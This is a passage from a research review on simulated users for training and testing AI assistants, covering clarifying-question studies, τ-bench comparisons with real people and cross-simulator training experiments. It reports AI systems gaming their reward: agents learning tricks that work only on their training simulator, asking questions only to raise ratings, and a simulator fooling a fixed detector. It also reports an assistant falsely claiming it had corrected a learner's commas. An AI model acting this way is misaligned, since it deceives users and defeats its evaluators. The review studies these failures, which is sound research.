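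The two assistants also had different screen layouts. The one that asked questions showed its answer in a separate column, which may have caused some of the difference. Sayres and colleagues chose this layout because of an earlier round of interviews, in which only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's questions. The questions were often buried in long replies, and one participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". In another round, the assistant asked questions for several turns before giving any answer. All ten participants replied to the questions, and eight preferred this to getting an answer first. A simulated user that reads every word and answers every question would not reveal that real users may leave questions unanswered.

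Questions can also help people who find it hard to describe what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* tested a system that asks multiple-choice questions illustrated with sample images. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) gave 128 people a design task, such as a logo or a poster, to carry out with their own idea. Half answered the system's questions, and half wrote and revised their own prompts. The group that answered questions rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher, based on the sum of four ratings. They did not report significantly more mental effort or frustration, although they found only 53% of the questions useful.

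Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, tested whether asking questions first still helps when people can correct the result afterwards. The study involved 65 people and the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Each person requested a short document, answered three questions, and then compared a version that used the answers with one that didn't. They preferred the version with answers in 41 cases and the other in 25. In 36 cases, people then revised one or both documents, after which the count was 18 to 13 and no longer statistically significant.

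The loss of significance is partly due to the smaller sample. Among people with a preference, the share favouring the version with answers fell only from 62% to 58%. When Tix asked which version was more useful as it stood, the share fell more, from 65% to 52%. So revising may provide much of the practical benefit of asking questions, but 36 cases are too few to be sure.

None of these three studies isolates the effect of practice with simulated users. Wen and colleagues' system chose its questions by a formula, Tix's models followed prompts, and Sayres and colleagues changed the layout as well as the model. M R and colleagues' image study is more direct because it compared the same assistant before and after such training. With the trained assistant, the gain in similarity between the written description and the reference was about twice as large (0.035 compared with 0.018). There was no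 significant advantage when participants answered at most one question, but a clear one when they answered three to five. This suggests that the gain came from the questions and answers, not from better guessing. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because participants chose how many questions to answer.

### "Is That Clear?"

These studies all looked at what people thought of the result or how closely it matched a target. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead examined whether clarifying questions change how carefully people check the answer.

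The 180 participants each received three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one part of the smart-lock decision, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the open preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it.

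Half the participants answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. The others got a recommendation immediately, with the open preferences filled in at random. The researchers prepared all the recommendations in advance. For every participant, one of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. In the smart-lock case, a participant who preferred to install the lock might get an installation plan with a part that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could catch the error by comparing the recommendation with them.

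The table shows the results. Effect size here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | *d* about 0.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | *d* about 0.4 |
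| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | *d* = −0.54 |
| Time spent judging it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | *d* = −0.42 |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | *d* = 0.38 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | +15 points |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | +13 points |

The questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations, by about the same amount, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. People who had answered questions also reported less need to double-check, but not significantly more trust in the assistant.

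People missed errors most often in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error was in one of those parts. When it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43%, only slightly more than the 39% in the group without questions. They also described the error in their request for changes less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23% of cases, compared with 37%).

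Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the plan may make that part of the decision feel settled. For example, a participant who says they want to install the lock themselves, and then reads a plan for doing so, may not think to check the delivery date. Alternatively, people may read less critically when a recommendation suits their preferences, whether or not anyone asked about them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the parts covered by questions were also the parts tailored to the participant. Testing an assistant that took the preferences from a saved profile, without asking, would help distinguish them.

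The result doesn't mean that assistants should stop asking questions. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases, as the questions were intended to achieve. In normal use, a good question might also prevent errors, but here the researchers kept the number of errors fixed. If people accept 52% of faulty recommendations instead of 39%, the assistant has to make at least a quarter fewer errors to keep the number of accepted errors from rising (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75).

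These percentages may not apply directly to everyday use. Two thirds of the recommendations contained an error, and participants lost nothing by accepting one. People spending their own money might check more carefully. But some errors are harder to spot than these. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that they could have caught by checking the sources.

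### Satisfaction and fit with intent

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the group that answered questions was more satisfied, even though both groups received the same number of recommendations that broke a requirement. This was partly reasonable, because their recommendations matched more of their preferences. But participants who had answered questions reported noticing only 40% of the errors, and people can't mark an assistant down for errors they don't notice. Users can therefore be satisfied with a result that fits the preferences they have just discussed but breaks a requirement the assistant ignored.

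This makes satisfaction a risky training target. If being asked questions makes people feel understood, an agent could earn higher ratings by asking questions whose answers don't affect its output. CollabLLM's engagement rating has the same weakness, although a language model gives that rating.

People may also dislike an assistant for reasons that have little to do with how well it serves them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an AI that people consulted about everyday tasks, two of which tended to flatter or agree with them. Participants' satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 with a version that had an objective manner and 4.41 with the ordinary version. They also became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. Losing confidence may be unpleasant, but it is useful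 if the opinion was poorly founded.

Wen and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of how well an AI's work fits a person's intentions in open-ended tasks, so they used their own questionnaire. A better test would judge the result separately from the experience of getting it. Before the conversation, participants could write down their requirements and preferences, ranked by importance, without showing them to the assistant. Afterwards, someone who hadn't seen the conversation could check the result against this list. The list would be something like the hidden intent in an elicitation environment, as M R and colleagues' target picture was, but it would contain the participants' own wishes.

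The GATE experiments tested how well the model predicted people's judgements of new cases, another measure that doesn't depend on whether they like the assistant. It shows what the assistant learned about a person, but not whether the assistant would act on it.

Researchers can plant errors, as Zheng and colleagues did, to test whether people still catch mistakes. They should then report the acceptance of correct and faulty results separately, because a single acceptance rate would make the questions in that study look like a pure improvement. They should also count the time people spend answering questions. Zheng and colleagues started timing when the recommendation arrived, so the shorter review times don't show that people finished sooner overall. For documents and bookings, researchers could follow up some weeks later to learn whether people used, changed or regretted the result.

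A list written in advance works less well if people discover what they want during the conversation. In Tix's study, 74% of participants agreed that the questions made them think about their request in ways they hadn't considered. An assistant that asks such questions might produce something better than what people first had in mind and still score badly against their original list. A second list written afterwards would include the new wishes, but researchers couldn't tell from it whether the assistant had uncovered those wishes or introduced them.

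## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

To find out how simulated users differ from real people, researchers give both the same tasks and the same agent, then compare the conversations. Experiments in which people only try out a finished assistant can't show how they differ from the simulated users it trained with. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison using τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

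### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer and follows a written instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

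The agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders. When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the shop's database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

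The designers rewrote the instructions until they left no choice open, so that each task had only one correct outcome. τ-bench therefore tests whether an agent can collect settled preferences and act on them within the shop's rules. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user also has tools.

### The User-Sim Index

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and participants rated the agent afterwards. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Most were role-playing simulators, but developers had trained four specifically to imitate users or sound human.

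The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages;
- information pattern, such as how much the user reveals early on;
- clarification, such as how often the user expresses doubt or asks questions;
- error reaction, such as emotional language, accusations and changes of plan;
- outcomes, meaning whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people;
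- ratings, meaning how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

The first four scores are averages of Sørensen–Dice coefficients. If *M* is how often the simulator does something and *H* is how often people do it, then

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. This gives 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so the same formula gives 47.6.

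For the outcome score, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands by difficulty. They then calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. The score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The rating score is 100 × (1 − the average difference in ratings), with all ratings rescaled from 0 to 1.

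The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3). People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups with one another.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
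| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

The index is a rough guide. The Dice coefficient depends on ratios, so a small difference in a rare behaviour can greatly affect the score. In a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini never did. That difference of less than one percentage point gives a score of 0. The style score also gives dashes as much weight as politeness, although dashes hardly matter to an agent learning what to ask.

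### The differences that matter for learning to ask

Simulated users tend to reveal information early. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and the order number, one participant replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. An agent that practises with such users rarely has to piece together a request from partial answers.

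Elicitation environments often have rules against this, but the rules can make simulated users less forthcoming than real people, as UserRL's test with helpful participants showed.

Simulated users also push back less when the agent gets something wrong. In an airline task, an agent retrieved the wrong booking, and the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to that booking. GPT-4o changed its plan or made an alternative request in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. If users go along with mistakes, an agent has less reason to check that it has understood them.

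In other settings, simulators can be too critical. Phan and colleagues describe an assistant that told an English learner it had corrected some missing commas when it hadn't. The learner accepted this and carried on chatting, but simulators based on assistant models pointed out the mistake. An agent trained with such simulators might come to rely on users to catch its errors.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that simulators lack realistic frustration, but their word counts are weak evidence for this. In the 50-task subset, people and GPT-5-mini each used emotional language in 1.3% of messages. The counts also cover all messages, not just those that follow an agent's error.

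The way conversations end is better evidence that simulated users lack impatience. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulators ended recorded chatbot conversations where the real users had. They measured this with F1, which penalises both missed and premature endings. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 1.4, and the best of the assistant models they told to act as users scored 15.3. An agent that practises with users who almost never leave can't learn when one more question would make a real user leave.

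### Higher success rates, and a doubtful measure of success

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks when working with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8% of tasks. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for agents.

Some of this difference may come from the experiment itself. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed τ-bench conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Real customers are also vague and make mistakes, but a participant can misread instructions about someone else's order, a mistake the actual customer wouldn't make.

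τ-bench's automatic score also often disagrees with the people in the conversation. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program scored as successes. Neither is a perfect standard. The program accepts only one final database state, even if another would have satisfied the customer, while a participant may not notice that the agent broke a rule or changed the wrong thing.

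Having the simulator rate the agent doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance. Training an agent on such ratings could therefore reward conversations that people find robotic.

### Some people are harder to simulate than others

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to test whether one simulated user can stand in for all of them. Most groups had about 40 people. Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The agent had succeeded in half of its runs on these tasks when GPT-4o also simulated the customer.

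The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and in 39.4% of those with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate comes from only 22 people. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the way people wrote.

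The calibration error, here on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.7 for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the African American Vernacular English speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. Differences in success rates between countries were not significant.

These errors are probably somewhat overstated. Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs, then compared its results with real people to those same runs. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks in the hardest group looked harder than they were. This may partly explain why the agent solved 30.8% of the supposedly impossible tasks with American participants. It doesn't explain why success differed between groups of people.

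Changing the simulator's prompt made its results more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Telling it to be less polite improved accuracy for participants in India and Kenya and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but reduced it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and home city reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and home city raised the error for Kenya by 8.6 points.

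### Better assistants don't make better simulated users

Naous and colleagues found that more capable models are often no better at imitating people. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the role of the user in only 39% of cases and otherwise tended to answer the question itself. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker assistant, stayed in the role in 80%. When the assistant suggested a different topic, GPT-4o-mini kept to its original goal in 89% of cases, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues later found a similar pattern outside the GPT family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on their index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

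Naous and colleagues think that training a model to be helpful, thorough and agreeable makes it worse at playing a user. They therefore built their simulator, UserLM, from a Llama model that had no assistant training, and fine-tuned it on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation. UserLM learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would stop. Its F1 score for ending conversations was 63.5.

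GPT-4o solved 57.4% of a set of coding and maths problems when UserLM played the user, and 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't test the same problems with real people as users. UserLM gave somewhat less of the necessary information and added new demands in 43.8% of conversations, so it may have made some problems unfairly hard.

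UserLM did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, scoring 62.0 on their index, below GPT-4o. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it included 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rate with UserLM and similar models to those models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM learned from short summaries of people's goals, while τ-bench gives the user a detailed script, so a simulator that resembles people in one setting may not in another.

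Better prompts are another possible remedy. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had more success with automatically evolved descriptions of users. The overlap between simulated and human behaviour, averaged over all the measured features, rose from 56% to 79%.

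### When the customers are real

Participants in both τ-bench studies acted out assigned goals. They had no money at stake and no reason to change their minds about wanting the product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid.

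Chen gave a simulator part of a real sales conversation with a parent and had it write the parent's next message. Another model classified this message and the one the parent actually sent. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages showed the parent considering the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

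Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), its average error fell from +0.24 to −0.04. It was still slightly too keen when simulating parents who never paid (+0.10), and it had become too reluctant when simulating those who did (−0.19). Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

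But the simulator saw only the conversation so far, so it couldn't know who would eventually pay. Even a perfect simulator with that limit would, on average, seem keener to buy than the parents who later left and more reluctant than those who later paid. The instruction may therefore have worked better than Chen suggests. The original simulator's overall bias towards buying is stronger evidence, although it comes from one service and involves a sales agent rather than an assistant trying to find out what someone wants.

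### Are simulators good enough for comparing agents?

Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable comparisons. They recommend testing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. A simulator that makes every agent look better by the same amount would still rank them correctly.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this approach. In its 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. They chose the problem or topic themselves, so the goals were more their own than in τ-bench. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants. The study compared these ratings with people's ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they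 are unrelated.

| | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, basic simulator | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation, simulator with a user profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Words per message, basic simulator | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, simulator with a user profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |

Each conversation with the profile-based simulator cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for one with a person. However, GPT-4o wrote each profile from a real person's conversation, so the method still needs human data. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to all but two weak assistants, so those two may account for part of the correlation.

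Other studies also suggest that simulators are better at separating good agents from bad ones than at ranking close competitors. *EIBench* (2026) tests how models handle emotional conversations. Its rankings from two simulators had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with people's preferences, but each simulator favoured its own model. The simulator in *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems much as an official evaluation had, with a correlation of 0.66 on a different measure. Among the six closest systems, the correlation was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next year's. Rival ways of training an agent often differ by only a few points, so simulators may not rank them reliably.

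Using several simulators is of limited help because different models share much of their error. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer survey questions as people from 12 countries and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Comparing countries cancelled some of the shared error, but reduced the average error only from 0.199 to 0.166.

A simulator can seem human and still be a poor tool for evaluating agents. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But in *SimEval-IR* (2026), Zerhoudi found almost no relation between how well simulators passed an automatic test of human-likeness and how well they ranked search systems (a correlation of 0.09). *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes the more relevant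 check of switching to a worse agent and seeing whether the simulated users become more frustrated and critical, as people do.

All this evidence concerns agents that hadn't trained with the simulator that tested them. Training favours whatever the simulator overrates, so a simulator that ranks existing agents well can still be wrong about whether training with it improved an agent. Tests with real people therefore matter most for agents trained with the simulator.

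## Experiments that change only the simulated user

Researchers can find out how a simulated user affects what an agent learns by training the same agent with several simulators and keeping everything else fixed. Schatzmann and colleagues did this with spoken-dialogue systems in 2005. They found that the strategy a system learned depended heavily on its simulator, and that a strategy trained with a crude simulator could do well with that simulator but fail with a more sophisticated one. This cast doubt on the common practice of training and testing with the same simulated user.

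Suh and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with language models and added a test with people. They build on a 2019 study of the cooperative video game Overcooked. In that study, an agent that practised with a model imitating human players learned to coordinate with real people. Agents that practise only with one another can settle on private conventions that confuse a human partner.

### One assistant, four simulated users

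Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulated user. The goals came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model summarised what each person had wanted, and the simulated user received the summary. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-player makes up the whole conversation from the summary. It follows the instructions that Wu and colleagues wrote for CollabLLM's simulated user.
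- The role-player with real openings sends the first message that the real person wrote and makes up the rest.
- The role-player with personas also starts from the real message, but in some conversations it is impatient, types carelessly, or asks for things the assistant can't do, such as checking a mailbox.
- The fine-tuned simulator starts from the real message and continues as WildChat users would. It learned from 268,636 conversations to predict what people write next and when they stop.

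Conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two language models that could see the user's goal then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and GRPO used the average rating as the reward. The rating covered how well the assistant addressed the goal, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. It included no separate score for finding out what the user left unsaid, so the experiment tests collaboration in general more than elicitation.

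### What 283 people preferred

The participants wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each worked with two of three assistants: the untrained one, one trained with the basic role-player, and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. After every message, they saw both assistants' replies side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. The win rate is the share of choices an assistant won, with a tie counting as half a win.

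| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player took on the order of 100,000 simulated conversations, but people could detect no improvement. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped only modestly, as participants still preferred the untrained assistant in about 42% of choices.

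This is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of simulated user affects how well an assistant serves people. It is less informative about asking questions. Participants often described the better assistant's replies as personal and attentive to context, and those of the assistant trained with the role-player as thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. The side-by-side choice also puts a clarifying question at a disadvantage, as it does when annotators rank replies. If the participant chooses a finished draft instead, the question goes unanswered.

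The two assistants in this test were trained with simulated users that differed in their opening messages as well as their replies. The basic role-player invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator began with real ones. Suh and colleagues' results on WildBench help separate the effect of the openings from that of the replies. WildBench contains 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply in each, and a panel of three other language models checks it against about 11 requirements.

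| Simulated user in training | Requirements met, 3B assistant | Requirements met, 1.5B assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 37.8% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 42.9% |

For the 3B assistant, the fine-tuned simulator leads the basic role-player by 7.9 points. Real opening messages account for 3.0 of these points, personas for 1.1, and the switch to fine-tuning for the remaining 3.8. Part of the advantage people noticed may therefore come from the real openings.

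Suh and colleagues trained each combination of assistant and simulator only once, so their confidence intervals account for chance in the test conversations but not for variation between training runs. It is therefore reassuring that the order was the same for the smaller assistant.

The effect of the simulator also depended on the task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator outscored the one trained with the basic role-player by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but the differences in maths and coding were not significant. The participants did only writing tasks, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most.

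The basic role-player's failure is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which gave its simulated user the same instructions and produced an assistant that people preferred to the untrained version. But the two experiments differ in many ways. CollabLLM used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, gave it a finished article to aim for, trained a larger assistant, and rewarded engagement and brevity as well as success. Each of its human participants also worked with a single assistant throughout, so a question could prove useful later. Practice with a role-player may work only under some rewards.

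### Testing each assistant with unfamiliar simulators

A cross-simulator evaluation tests an agent with simulated users it did not train with. Suh and colleagues also included a second fine-tuned simulator, which they trained on later WildChat conversations with other OpenAI models and did not use to train any assistant. For comparison, they trained one assistant without a simulated user. It was given real conversations that stopped at a user message and wrote a single reply to each, which the usual judges rated.

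The table shows the judges' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, named after the user it trained with.

| Tested with | Untrained | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
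| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because cooperative users raise any assistant's score. With the basic role-player as the user, the assistant that trained with it scores almost as high as the best. With either fine-tuned simulator, it is nearly 10 points behind. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row, including the rows for the three role-players it did not train with. Its lead over the assistant trained with real openings also grows as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator get longer.

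Suh and colleagues suggest that such tests can serve as a practical proxy for tests with people. The table ranks the assistants in the right order but exaggerates how much training helped. With the second fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scores 11.9 points above the untrained one, while people saw no difference between them. The simulated tests' scores came from the same judges that had supplied the training reward, so part of the gain may come from learning to score well with those judges, which changing only the simulated user doesn't reveal.

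The assistant trained without a simulated user beat all three role-players' assistants on WildBench and tied with the fine-tuned simulator's, winning 49.3% of comparisons. It had an advantage there because WildBench, like its training, requires a single reply to a real conversation. In the cross-simulator tests, the fine-tuned simulator's assistant led it by 0.9 to 2.2 points. People never compared these two assistants. Much of the benefit may therefore come from exposure to what real users write, and a shorter procedure without any simulated conversation might capture most of it.

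### Larger simulators

Replacing the role-player's model with a more capable one did not help. With personas, assistants trained with the original Qwen2.5 model as the user met 57.7% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 57.5% for the newer Qwen3-14B and 59.2% for Qwen3-32B. None of these differences is significant. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently but is no more like a person.

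Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. Assistants trained with 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter simulators met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. The difference between the first two was not significant, so the evidence that size helps comes from the largest simulator. The larger simulators also predicted real users' words better, which fits the explanation that they helped by simulating people's behavior more accurately.

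### How an agent can exploit its simulator

An assistant may do worse with an unfamiliar user because it has learned tricks that work only on the simulated user it trained with, or because the new user does things it has never practised handling. Both explanations are consistent with Suh and colleagues' scores.

An agent can learn tricks more easily when the simulated user is predictable. A language model's temperature sets how much its replies vary from one run to the next. At a low temperature, the simulated user answers a given message in nearly the same way every time. If an odd phrase once got it to reveal everything, the phrase will keep working, and training will reinforce it. A higher temperature makes the trick less reliable, but the replies still follow the same general habits. Suh and colleagues set all their simulators to a temperature of 0.7, so temperature doesn't explain why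 the role-players were worse training partners.

Researchers can also make the score harder to exploit. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated more than 20,000 practice tasks in areas such as travel, insurance and health care. Each task has a working database that rejects forbidden changes, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns credit for each action that brings the database closer to that state, but none for its messages alone, however persuasive they are. If the database starts with four differences from the correct state, an action that removes one earns about 0.25. The agent receives a fixed penalty for trying to break a rule.

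Zeng and colleagues also removed tool names and internal identifiers from the simulated user's instructions. The instructions give the user's goal and the reasons for it, but not the steps the agent should take. Otherwise, an agent might learn to get the solution from the user.

These measures do more to make the score reliable than to make the conversation realistic. The simulated user still decides what to reveal and when, so an agent can reach the right database state without cheating and still learn to depend on that user's cooperation. Zeng and colleagues' trained agent completed 79.5% of the tasks in τ²-bench, compared with 40.7% for the model before training. But τ²-bench also uses simulated customers, so this result doesn't show how well the agent would do with people.

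Simulators can exploit their own training in the same way. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator for fooling a detector, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages. In the final tests, 11.3% of its conversations passed as human with at least one of three other detectors, compared with 42.0% for a simulator trained with no reward for sounding natural.

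Retraining the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations raised the share to 71.8%. Dann and colleagues' proposal for simulators is similar in that one learner searches for errors that the other must then correct. Assistants also change during training, and Suh and colleagues warn that this can lead a fine-tuned simulator into conversations unlike any it was trained on. They suggest branching short simulated conversations off real ones, or collecting new human data as the assistant improves. Short simulations limit the build-up of errors, but they can end before the benefit of a clarifying question appears.

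### MIMESIS, a simulator built for training agents

Phan and colleagues at Meta built MIMESIS to be both realistic and useful for training. They trained versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages. They first trained the model to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples. They then trained it to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, whose participants reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which covers 13 awkward behaviours that a language model had identified in ThoughtTrace.

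Some of these users judge a reply by a standard they never stated, add requirements after the work has started, pile up restrictions, contradict themselves or change goals. Some don't fully answer clarifying questions, insist on something impossible, complain without explaining what is wrong, or drop a subject before it is resolved. Others blame the assistant for not guessing what they left out, state falsehoods as facts, put many demands in one message or belittle the assistant. Judging a reply by an unstated standard was by far the most common behavior, at 40.7% of the counted cases. Refusing to answer a clarifying question, or answering only part of it, made up 11.1%.

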